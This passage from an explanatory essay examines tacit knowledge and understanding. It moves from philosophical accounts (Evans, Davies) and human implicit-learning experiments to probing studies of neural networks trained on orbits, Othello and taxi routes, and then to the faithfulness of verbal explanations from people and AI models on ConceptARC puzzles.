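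Suppose a teacher explains "Harry is sad" and "John is happy" to both speakers. The speaker who picks up principles can now understand "Harry is happy" and "John is sad", even if she has never heard them. She could learn the whole language from ten well-chosen sentences, each with a new name and a new predicate, while the phrasebook speaker has to be taught all 100.

The two speakers also forget in different ways. If an injury destroys the state that connects "Harry" with Harry, the speaker with principles loses all ten sentences about him and keeps the other ninety. The phrasebook speaker can lose "Harry is sad" and keep "Harry is happy", and it would be a strange coincidence if she lost exactly the ten sentences about Harry. An observer can therefore tell which speaker has the principles without asking either of them to state them.

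### A common cause

The philosopher Martin Davies made Evans's condition more precise by requiring a common cause. *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (Heal, 1994) summarises his view that a person tacitly knows a theory if they have a separate inner element for each of its propositions, and these elements cause beliefs in the same pattern as the propositions entail conclusions. For example, the principles that give the meanings of "Harry is sad" and "John is happy" also entail the meaning of "Harry is happy". So the states that cause a speaker to understand the first two sentences must together be enough to make her understand the third.

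Davies then found a counterexample. In it, a phrasebook speaker's brain stores her 100 entries in separate compartments, arranged in ten rows and ten columns. By chance, each row holds the sentences with a particular name, and each column holds those with a particular predicate. Nutrients reach the compartments along the rows and columns. If the supply to Harry's row fails, she loses all ten sentences about Harry, exactly as if she had lost a principle, even though she has only ever had a list.

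Davies therefore added a test of revision. Suppose each speaker learns that "is sad" in "Harry is sad" really means "is tired". A speaker with principles will also reinterpret the nine other sentences with that predicate, such as "John is sad". The speaker with the compartments will correct only the entry for "Harry is sad", because the supply lines carry nutrients and no information about meaning.

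| What happens | List of 100 | List with shared supply lines | 21 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher explains "Harry is sad" and "John is happy" | Understands those two | Understands those two | Also understands "Harry is happy" and "John is sad" |
| An injury affects sentences about Harry | Can lose one and keep the rest | Can lose all ten together | Can lose all ten together |
| The speaker learns what "is sad" means in one sentence | Corrects one sentence | Corrects one sentence | Corrects ten sentences |

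The way speakers adjust to a change in their language can even show whether they have 21 principles or 20. A third speaker might have only 20 because she has no general principle for combining names with predicates, and her principle for each predicate includes its own instructions. If the language changed so that the predicate came first, she would have to change ten principles, while the speaker with 21 could adjust by changing one. On Davies's account, this is a case where "a 5% difference", the�phrase in the title of his 1987 paper, can matter.

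This largely answers Quine, because two theories that assign the same meanings to the same sentences can still imply different patterns of learning, loss and revision. But the essay *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) doubts that Davies has excluded every arrangement like the nutrient supply, since he doesn't fully explain what makes a causal process a matter of information. It also reports an objection from the philosopher Crispin Wright that the patterns might show sensitivity only to the forms of words, not to their meanings. This objection is serious for theories of meaning but matters less for the tank, where the question is only whether some part of the operator's model tracks the leak.

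Repairing the tank also tests how each person revises their forecasts. The operator with the two-part model revises all his forecasts at once, while the record-keeper has to correct her notebook one entry at a time. The operator with the fused formula falls in between. After a few mornings of surprising levels, he may adjust the formula, which would revise all his forecasts together. He has a generalisation about the tank, though it is cruder than the two-part model.

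Tacit knowledge of a rule does not require sentences in the head. Heal imagines someone who carries a spare heart inside her and runs it to predict how other people's hearts will respond to three flights of stairs. The size of the spare heart would affect one group of her predictions, and the strength of its muscle would affect another, just as separate statements in a theory would. On Davies's account, she would therefore have a tacit theory of hearts. Heal finds this result awkward because it threatens to erase the difference between using a theory of other people's minds and simulating their thoughts. But the result helps the operator, because an internal model that he can run and alter part by part counts as tacit knowledge of how the tank works.

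### Whether tacit knowledge is knowledge

Evans denied that a speaker's tacit principles are beliefs. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, explains Evans's reason with the example of a rat that avoids a food after being sick. The rat's "belief" that the food is poisonous only makes it avoid the food. A person with the same belief might keep the food away from his family, feed it to them, or take a little every day to build up resistance, depending on what else he believes and wants. Evans thought that a speaker's principles are more like the rat's state, since she can use them only for speaking and understanding.

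*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that such a state is not knowledge of any kind, because it has no connection with the speaker's reasons or concepts. Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, disagrees. She distinguishes tacit states, which are isolated from the rest of a person's thinking, from *implicit* knowledge, which a person can reason with but not put into words. She argues that speakers' knowledge of facts about meaning is implicit, because they use these facts as reasons when they choose and interpret words for many different purposes.

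Her argument is more convincing for the meanings of whole sentences than for the principles behind them. When Cinderella hears "It's almost midnight" and runs, she does so partly because she knows what the sentence means, but she could know that whether she had 21 principles or a phrasebook. The operator, by contrast, can use what he knows about the leak to keep the level steady, save water, decide whether a repair is worth the plumber's fee, or deliberately ruin the owner's carpet. What he knows therefore passes Evans's own test for belief, which does not require him to say anything.

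The philosopher Thomas Nagel proposed another test of whether people know an unstated rule, which is to show it to them. If they recognise it "from the inside" as the rule they had been following, and not merely by observing their own behaviour, Nagel thinks there is good reason to say they knew it. Stephen Stich replied that most rules in a real grammar are too abstract and technical for speakers to recognise this way. The operator might well agree as soon as the plumber tells him that half the water leaks out each night. But his agreement would be weak evidence, because people also readily accept false explanations of their own behaviour.

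### The sugar factory

Psychologists have looked for unstated knowledge in systems whose rules they wrote themselves. In one well-known task, a participant manages a simulated sugar factory by choosing how many workers to hire, and tries to keep the output at 9,000 tons. The rule, which Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, set out in full, is:

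next output = 2 × workers − last output

The next output is twice the number of workers minus the last output, with workers in hundreds and output in thousands of tons, both from 1 to 12. If the last output was 5,000 tons and the participant hires 800 workers, the next output is 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, or 11,000 tons. If she keeps the same 800 workers, the output falls back to 16 − 11 = 5, or 5,000 tons. If she had hired 700 instead of 800 at the start, the output would have been 14 − 5 = 9, or 9,000 tons, which is on target. The program also raises or lowers the output by 1,000 tons on about two trials in three to make the rule harder to find. The experimenters accept anything from 8,000 to 10,000 tons as on target.

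Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, ran three experiments in which people controlled computer-simulated systems and then answered a written questionnaire. Practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering questions about them, and better controllers tended to give worse answers. Verbal instruction improved people's answers, but it improved their control only when they also talked aloud as they worked. Talking aloud had no effect by itself.

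This is a *dissociation*, a finding that one ability is present without another that was expected to go with it. The participants who practised resemble the operator, and those who were only instructed resemble the reciter. Donald Broadbent and his colleagues concluded that people have two ways of learning. One is selective, takes effort and produces knowledge that people can report, while the other passively picks up which events go together.

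Buchner and colleagues found a simpler explanation for why people who controlled the factory well answered questions about it poorly. The factory has 12 possible outputs and 12 possible workforce sizes, which makes 144 combinations. Someone who controls it well stays near the target and sees only a few of them. One question in the original study was what would happen if a factory producing 6,000 tons then used 900 workers. The answer is 12,000 tons, but a good controller would have hired 700 or 800 workers in that situation and so would never have seen the result of hiring 900.

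To test this explanation, Buchner and colleagues repeated the task with 38 students in Bonn, who each completed two blocks of 30 trials and then answered 12 questions. Two experiments confirmed the main predictions, though only under certain conditions. Participants with better control had seen fewer different combinations, and those who had seen more combinations answered more questions correctly. The researchers didn't expect this pattern in complete beginners, who would do badly at both control and questions, or in people who had worked out the equation, who would do well at both.

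The scores also suggest that the students had learned little of the rule. They were on target in about 8 trials out of 30 in the first block and about 9 in the second, and the best individual scores were 16 and 19. Someone choosing workers at random would succeed about 4 times in 30, while someone who always used the equation would succeed about 25 times, missing only when the program's random changes pushed the output out of range. Most of the students had clearly learned something, but few of them were probably using the factory's equation, even unconsciously.

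### Artificial grammars

The psychologist Arthur Reber had been reporting similar results since 1967 with artificial grammars, which are small sets of rules for producing strings of letters. In a simplified example, a string must start with T, continue with any number of Ps, and end with either S or VX. TPPS and TPVX follow these rules, but TPSV does not. Reber asked people to memorise strings without telling them that there were any rules. He then told them that rules existed and asked them which new strings followed them. In his first study they were right nearly four times out of five, compared with the half they would have got right by guessing. But they could say very little about the rules.

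Reber concluded that participants had learned the structure of the grammar without being aware of it. His result is better evidence for an unstated generalisation than the sugar factory experiment, because the test strings were new and participants could not have memorised them.

David Shanks and Mark St John challenged both kinds of study in a 1994 review. They argued that a study must meet two conditions to show that knowledge is unconscious. The *information criterion* requires the experimenter to ask about the same information that produced the good performance. The *sensitivity criterion* requires a test that can detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. Shanks and St John concluded that no study had convincingly met both.

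The sugar-factory questionnaire does badly on the information criterion, because its questions cover situations that good controllers never needed to know about. Reber's participants may not have needed to know the whole grammar either. A person who had noticed only that S never comes before V could reject TPSV without knowing the rest of the grammar. In 1990 Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found that people who had studied only pairs of letters from the strings could sort new strings nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings. Someone like this may be unable to state the grammar because she doesn't know it. If asked about pairs of letters instead, she might be able to report everything she knows.

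The sensitivity criterion is hard to meet because a general question such as "What were the rules?" does little to help people remember small details. They may also not mention a hunch they don't trust. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) discusses how hard it is to test whether knowledge is explicit, and examines whether people who have learned to run the sugar factory can pass on what they know. This is a fairer test than asking them to write down the equation, since someone can give useful advice ("when output is low, hire about 700") without having a complete rule.

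These objections don't rule out all the evidence for unreportable knowledge. In 1992 Barbara Knowlton, Seth Ramus and Larry Squire showed patients with amnesia strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar. The patients sorted new strings about as well as other people, but were much worse at recognising which strings they had already seen. They are therefore unlikely to have sorted the new strings by deliberately remembering old ones. But the result doesn't show whether their knowledge was a rule, a set of letter pairs or some other trace of the strings.

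### Remembered cases

In a 1995 study, Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey investigated what sugar-factory controllers had learned. After practising, participants chose a workforce for each of several old and new situations in the factory, without seeing the results. They did best in old situations where they had already made a successful choice. Someone who knew the equation would have done just as well in new situations, but the participants had little to guide them there. They seemed to be relying on a memory of what had worked before, similar to the record-keeper's notebook.

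In a later study, Dienes and Fahey found that participants could choose well in situations they had met before, whether or not they recognised them. So their memory of particular cases was partly tacit. This separates two explanations that researchers on unconscious learning had often conflated. A person may be unable to report what guides her because it is a general rule she has no words for, or because it is a large number of particular cases she doesn't consciously remember. In the second case, she has tacit knowledge but no generalisation.

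Reber tried to show that his participants had learned something more general than individual examples. In 1969 he changed all the letters but kept the grammar, and people still did better than they would have with a new grammar. But in 1991 Lee Brooks and John Vokey pointed out that a string in new letters can remind someone of a particular old one. XMMR resembles TPPS, for instance, because the middle two letters are the same in each. Noticing this takes some abstraction but no knowledge of the grammar, and Brooks and Vokey found that such resemblances accounted for part of the benefit.

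The best evidence that people have general rules they can't state comes from ordinary language. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children aged four to seven a picture of an invented creature and told them it was a wug. When she showed them two, about nine in ten said "wugs", a word they could never have heard. About as many gave "glasses" as the plural of "glass", but only about a third gave "tasses" as the plural of the invented word "tass". Most of the children had apparently learned "glasses" as a separate word, while they produced "wugs" from something more general.

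A sceptic can reply that the children were copying known words that sound similar, such as "bugs" and "rugs". If so, they may fail Davies's test, since no single state would produce all their plurals. Even then, they went beyond the words they had stored, which the record-keeper cannot do with her notebook, and a four-year-old probably could not explain how. In Berko's study, as in Evans's small language, the evidence for a generalisation comes from how a speaker handles new cases, not from her ability to describe it.

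The same kind of test would be informative in the sugar factory. Suppose that after practising with a target of 9,000 tons, a controller suddenly has to produce 3,000. If the last output was 5,000, the equation gives 400 workers, since 8 − 5 = 3. Someone who remembers only what worked for 9,000 tons will hire 700 again or start guessing. A controller who hires 400, and chooses equally well from other outputs she has never had to bring down to 3,000, has much more than a list of past successes, even if she can say only that 400 felt right.

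## Does accurate prediction show that the underlying rule was learned?

Researchers can test artificial neural networks with new tasks, much like the new target for the sugar-factory controller, and they have two advantages over psychologists. They can generate the training data from a rule they choose, so they know exactly what there was to learn. They can also read and change the numbers inside the network afterwards.

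A neural network turns inputs into outputs through a long series of simple calculations. The adjustable numbers in those calculations are its *parameters*, and training changes them little by little until the outputs match the data. If the task is to predict what comes next, finding the rule behind the data helps only to the extent that it improves the predictions.

### Orbits without Newton's law

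Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a network on the orbits of planets. Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that it follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also covers cannonballs:

force = G × mass of star × mass of planet ÷ distance²

In Newton's law of gravitation, G is a constant, and the force is a quarter as strong at twice the distance. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that could match Kepler's predictions had also learned something like Newton's law.

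They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a *transformer*, the type of network behind language models, with 109 million parameters to predict each position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.) One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

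The researchers then trained the network further, or *fine-tuned* it, on a new task. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated solar systems, asking only for the strength of the force. To find out what law the network's answers followed, they used *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of the answers gave five different formulas, all wrong. One contained only a single mass, under which a planet's distance from its star would make no difference to the pull.

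A control experiment showed that the task was not too hard. The researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that answers each question using the two most similar cases on record. Symbolic regression then recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

### The inductive bias probe

Force might still have been an unlucky choice of task, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend limited evidence in one way rather than another. Many curves pass through two points on a graph, for example, and someone who always draws the straight one has a bias towards straight lines. Evans's test for telling a list from a set of principles used the same idea.

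The procedure is easiest to follow in the study's smallest example, a walker on a row of five squares. The network sees only lists of moves (left, right or stay) and learns to predict the next one. The walker starts on square 1, so "right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2. The test then runs as follows:

1. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the trained network on 100 lists of moves, each with the label of the square where it ends.
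3. They have this copy label lists that were not among the 100.
4. They repeat all this with a fresh copy and fresh labels, 100 times in total.

If the network sorts lists of moves by where the walker ends up, it will always give "right" and "right, right, left" the same label, and it will often give different labels to lists that end on different squares. The researchers score these two properties separately, with 0 for a network whose answers carry no information about the squares and 1 for a perfect one. The transformer scored 0.48 for matching lists that end on the same square and 0.68 for distinguishing lists that end on different squares, even though every move it had predicted was legal. An older type of network, which updates a running summary after each move, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

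For the orbits, each of the 100 small tasks was to compute a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, which together determine the planets' future motion. The fine-tuned copies gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and their answers differed when the states were very similar.

In a study of networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, every network predicted legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but exactly the same moves were legal on its version as on the real one. The network seemed to keep just enough information to predict the next move, much as the operator with the fused formula keeps just enough to predict tomorrow's level.

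Another of the study's results suggests that a network can score low on the probe and still have learned something. Training the transformer to predict Othello moves did not improve its probe scores. But when the transformer learned to identify which colour had more discs on the board, that earlier training raised its accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent, so it must have learned something about the board from predicting moves.

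### Did fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that Vafa and colleagues found no physics because their probe alters the network by fine-tuning it. They trained a transformer of the same size on orbits, then looked for the force without changing the network's parameters. They used a *linear probe*, which is a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network. In 50 tests under conditions outside the training data, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After fine-tuning of the kind Vafa and colleagues used, the correlation was 0.05. A weighted sum of the raw positions had a correlation of only 0.45, so the network had done much of the computation of the force itself.

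Internò and colleagues blame the narrow data used for fine-tuning, in which every star had the same mass. As the network adapted to these data, its internal record of speed and distance grew weaker. This may well explain the failure on our own solar system, which has only one star, but not the five wrong formulas, because the stars in that experiment varied in mass.

Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have already learned something it hadn't. Internò and colleagues trained networks on simulations of an exploding star, but none learned to predict them well. A linear probe found almost nothing, and its estimates of the star's energy were off by 140 per cent on average. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18 per cent, but it did so by teaching the network something it hadn't learned before.

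A correlation of 0.91 leaves about a sixth of the variation in the force unexplained. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted contains the correct 1/distance² term plus an extra term. More fundamentally, researchers may be able to read a quantity from a network that does not use it. *LAWFUL* (2026), a paper on networks that predict physical systems, separates three questions: whether the network represents the law, whether its calculations use that representation, and whether the representation holds wherever the law does. The linear probe answers the first question and part of the third. Vafa and colleagues asked something closer to the second, whether the network uses the law when it learns something new. Both teams could be right if the network contains a rough record of the force but makes little use of it on new tasks.

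### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in the original training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network a separate symbol for each bin. At the start of training, the network's codes for neighbouring bins were no more alike than its codes for distant ones, so it had to learn from the data which bins were close together, and it never fully did. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained network, they could recover the coordinates from these codes with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions for two bodies, the network couldn't work out the distance between them, which it needed to work out the force.

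One remedy is to use fewer bins. In experiments with a point that swings back and forth, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map when the number of bins doubled. Another is to supply the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins.

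When the improved network could see the last 100 positions, it modelled orbits by their geometry, as Kepler did, rather than by force, as Newton did. It encoded the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force less well. The pattern reversed when it could see only the last two positions.

| | Network that sees 100 positions | Network that sees 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the shape of the ellipse | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
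| R² for the force | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |
| Accuracy of predicted orbits | higher | lower |

A network given 100 positions of a planet can fit an ellipse to them and follow it round, but a network given only two has to compute how far the sun's pull shifts the planet. With no force acting on it, the planet would continue in a straight line and cover the same distance in the next interval as in the last. The shift from that line is proportional to the pull, and in the units of this simulation it is about 0.04 for a planet at distance 1 and about 0.01 for a planet at distance 2.

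The bottom row of the table matters most for judging understanding by prediction. The Keplerian network predicted orbits better than the Newtonian one because fitting an ellipse to many positions averages out the errors in individual positions. Training for accuracy therefore did not favour representing the force, and an examiner who compared only the predictions would have preferred the network that represented it less well. A what-if question should separate the two networks. Suppose a passing body knocks a planet off course. A force-based prediction needs only the next two positions, but a network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions will predict wrongly until all 100 come from the new orbit.

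A transformer trained only to predict positions did come to encode the force almost exactly, so the original failure was not inevitable. But the decisive change depended on knowing the answer in advance, because Liu and colleagues chose two positions knowing that Newton's mechanics needs no more. Their simulation also gave every star the same pull. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, some stars were up to ten times as massive as others, and two positions don't reveal a star's mass, so the same remedy would have needed changes to work there. Liu and colleagues also used linear probes, so it remains open whether their Newtonian network would use forces to solve new problems.

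### Different procedures with the same answers

Even if a network predicted every possible case correctly, its predictions would not show which procedure it follows. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a small circuit equivalent to four switches controlling a lamp. The circuit checks whether the first two switches are in the same position and whether the last two are, and it lights the lamp if both checks give the same result. A different device could count the switches that are up and light the lamp if the number is even, and it would agree with the circuit on all 16 settings of the switches.

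An engineer can tell them apart by changing the result of an intermediate step. When all four switches are down, both pairs match and the lamp is on. If she changes the result of the second check to "no match" without moving the switches, the lamp in the circuit goes out. For Geiger and colleagues, a system carries out a procedure if its parts correspond to the procedure's steps, so that changing a part has the same effect as changing the corresponding step. They add that researchers must restrict what counts as a correspondence, or they will find far too many procedures in the same system.

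This kind of test has overturned one well-known negative result. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. Their most accurate network made legal turns 99 per cent of the time. But the map they reconstructed from its routes contained many streets that don't exist, and the network's performance dropped sharply when they forced it to take detours. They concluded that it was far from having learned the city's street map.

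Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside that network and found a very accurate map, with a distinct code for nearly every one of more than 4,000 intersections. Given an intersection's code and the direction of a turn, they could identify the next intersection 89 per cent of the time. They also showed that the network used the map. Mid-ride, they replaced the code for the taxi's position with the code for another intersection, one move from the destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they tested, the network chose the turn that led from the new position to the destination in more than half of the trials.

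The network made illegal turns because it lost track of the taxi's position. The codes for different intersections overlap, and on long rides, when the taxi is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection fades and a wrong one can take over. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. People who know a city well can also get lost in it, so a network's mistakes in unfamiliar conditions are weaker evidence of a missing rule than they seem. But the map depended on the training data. The network with the good map was trained on random wandering, while one trained only on shortest routes had reliable codes for just 13 per cent of the intersections.

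### Freeborn's conditions for understanding

These experiments show what networks contain, but whether any of it amounts to understanding depends on what understanding requires. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes an account that could apply to people and machines alike. An agent has *systematic understanding* of some property of a system if it meets three conditions:

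- It contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities in the system, in Dennett's sense of real patterns, and is not just a memorised list.
- Stable *bridge principles* connect the model to the system. In a network, these are the fixed routines that turn things in the world into inputs and outputs into predictions.
- The agent can use the model to derive reliable predictions about the property.

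Understanding in this sense comes in degrees and doesn't require words. According to Freeborn, a physicist who catches a ball without calculating its path tacitly understands how it moves. By this standard, even the operator with the fused formula understands how his tank behaves on ordinary nights. Freeborn also mentions a stronger, causal kind of understanding, which would require correct predictions about interventions, but does not develop it.

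Under the third condition, Freeborn doesn't credit an agent with what only an outside investigator can learn by probing it. By that standard, the network of Vafa and colleagues understands to some degree where planets will be, but not the forces on them, even if Internò and colleagues are right that a probe can find those forces inside it.

Freeborn's clearest example of a network that meets the conditions is arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, where 110 + 5 = 2. Freeborn trained a small transformer on 60 per cent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. It first memorised these pairs, answering nearly all of them correctly but getting most of the others wrong. After much more training, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose steeply to almost 100 per cent. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier worked out that a similar network represents each number as a rotation and adds two numbers by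 combining their rotations. Full turns make no difference, so the sum wraps around as it does on the clock. The network formed this compact rule from examples alone, but its training penalised large parameters, and without that penalty such networks go on memorising.

Freeborn also discusses Othello, where the conclusion seems to conflict with that of Vafa and colleagues. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of moves. They could tell from the numbers inside it whether a square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only about 2 per cent. When they altered those numbers to change a disc on the internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for positions that can't occur in a real game. So a network can use an internal board to predict moves, but the results of Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks make little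 use of the board when they learn something else. Evans's rat was similarly limited, since it could use what it had learned about a food for only one purpose.

The two remaining cases are weaker. In one, a network learned to assign numbers to points in space, with zero marking the surface of a ring. The surface it learned has exactly one hole, although the training data included no explicit information about holes. But a separate program has to extract the surface before anyone can count the holes, and Freeborn treats this program as part of the agent in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. In the other case, a network fitted Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars and arrived at an orbital period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (how far the orbit departs from a circle) of 0.096, compared with the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn had built the ellipse into the system, so the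 network only had to find the right numbers. A version without the ellipse learned the planet's apparent path across the sky, including its backward loops, but nothing about the shape of its orbit.

### Fractured understanding

Freeborn's main claim about present networks, the *fractured understanding hypothesis*, is that their understanding is often real but consists of many pieces, each reliable in its own region, instead of a few principles that cover everything. A change that makes no difference to the system being predicted can move a case from one piece to another and so change the network's answer. Some pieces may track a feature that merely accompanied the right one in the training data. Freeborn cites Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than by memorisation or a general method.

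Freeborn gives three reasons to expect this. Large networks have room for a patchwork of partial solutions. Training improves them in small steps, so it tends to reach a patchwork before a more unified solution. Once the predictions are good enough, little in training pushes the network to reorganise. The 113-hour clock fits this explanation, since the penalty on large parameters kept pushing the network to reorganise after it had memorised its examples.

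The five incompatible laws of gravity look like a clear case of fracturing, but they came from a fine-tuned network, and fine-tuning may have caused some of the fracturing. The Keplerian network of Liu and colleagues fits the hypothesis less well. It did not learn the force, but it did learn a single rule, the ellipse, that covers every orbit in their data. The taxi network had a good map but did not reliably track its position on it. Fracturing is thus one of several ways an accurate predictor can fall short, and we have to examine the network's internals to tell which has occurred. Freeborn accepts that some networks do reach a unified rule.

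Other recent studies give mixed evidence. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) reviews networks trained on biological data and reaches a pessimistic conclusion. It cites evidence that models of gene activity learn which genes are active together instead of which genes control which, and that they predict the effects of disturbing a gene no better than simpler methods do. The second finding matters more because it concerns a what-if question. The review's most striking example, however, comes from models that learn physics, where newer experiments have been more encouraging. By contrast, *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports that small networks trained only to predict the next symbol formed an internal measure of which way the evidence pointed about a hidden cause. Their codes for the symbols also reflected each variable's role in the process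 that generated the data.

### Larger models

Researchers trained most of these networks on only one task, so the results don't settle the question for the largest current models. Those models learn from enormous amounts of text, including many statements of Newton's law, so they don't have to discover it from a table of positions. The question for them is whether they apply the law where it is relevant. Freeborn leaves language models for later work, on the grounds that understanding a language and understanding the world it describes need separate evidence.

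Vafa and colleagues ran a small experiment with three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked for the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor, and none of the models' answers followed Newton's law. Any of the three could have recited the law, but the experiment is only limited evidence that they resemble the reciter. The prompt described the numbers only as "outcomes" and never mentioned forces, and the experiment covered just five solar systems. Newer models have since replaced all three. Vafa and colleagues could not run the full inductive bias probe on the three models because the companies that own them don't let outsiders fine-tune them in the way the probe requires.

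## Is a correct verbal explanation evidence of understanding?

Outsiders usually can't look inside the largest language models, but anyone can ask a model which rule it is using. The answer may be false of the system, or it may not be a *faithful explanation*, one that names what produced the behaviour.

The man who blames evaporation for the falling level describes his own reasoning accurately, but he is wrong about the tank. An operator with only the fused formula, however, may have heard the plumber mention a leak. If asked why he expects a level of 5, he may answer that half the water leaks out. That is true of the tank, but nothing in his model represents a leak, so he didn't use the leak to make his prediction. An examiner who hears only his answer will mistake him for the operator with the two-part model.

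### People's reports of their own reasons

People often explain their own judgements inaccurately without meaning to. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and rely on general beliefs about why people do things to explain them. As evidence, they noted that people who had only heard about such experiments tended to guess the same reasons that participants gave.

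In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) review this research because they think explanations from AI models raise the same problem. They also describe experiments on *choice blindness*, in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces. On some trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the faces and asked participants to explain their choice. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers found few systematic differences in wording between these explanations and the ones people gave for their real choices.

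Smith and Miller argued in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had concluded too much, because their experiments compared what individuals said with effects measured across groups. Suppose that 40 of 100 shoppers choose the pair on the right, where chance would give 25. Position may have influenced only 15 of the 40. The other 25 would then be correct to deny its influence, but the experiment can't show which shoppers it influenced.

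Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can often report what they are attending to while they work on a task, but usually have to infer why they reached a conclusion. A later review of 94 studies supports this distinction. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on people's accuracy on average, but instructions to describe or explain their thinking changed how they performed. Even mistaken reports may not be entirely invented. A 2021 study of choice blindness found that people's reports drew on both internal evidence from the original decision and misleading feedback about their choice, and relied more on the feedback when the internal evidence was weak.

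These mistakes concern why people chose something, not how a thing works. A mechanic may be wrong about which sound led her to suspect the fuel pump and still be right that the pump has failed and why. Hills lists explaining something in one's own words among the abilities that make up understanding. She means explaining the fact, so the mechanic has this ability even though she is wrong about what made her suspect the pump. An unfaithful explanation is therefore weak evidence against understanding. But because explanations can be unfaithful, a correct one is also weaker evidence *for* understanding, since the words may not come from whatever guides the speaker's predictions and plans.

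### Right answers from unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) compared AI models' answers to puzzles with the rules the models stated. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, which has 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The researchers gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for both the resulting grid and the rule in words. The models saw the grids as pictures in one version and as tables of digits, one digit per colour, in the other.

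The researchers then graded each rule by hand as the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted all the examples, or wrong. In one puzzle the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This fitted the examples only because of how the researchers happened to number the colours, and it gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle the answer was the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to list the rarest digits in order and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

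The table shows the results when the models could also run computer code.

| | Correct grids, digits | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Intended rule stated, pictures | Correct grids, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 40.0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 23.5% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 14.4% | 6.9% |

People who saw the puzzles as pictures solved 73 per cent of them, slightly fewer than o3 solved when given them as digits. But people gave an unintended or wrong rule for only about 7 per cent of their correct answers. Anyone who looked only at the scores would conclude that o3 grasped the concepts about as well as people did.

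The human figure is uncertain because it comes from an earlier study that kept no rules for puzzles people got wrong, and about 19 per cent of the rules for their correct answers were missing or too unclear to grade. If all of those answers had relied on unintended rules, the human figure would be about 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. People also never saw the digits, so nobody knows whether they would have used the same shortcuts.

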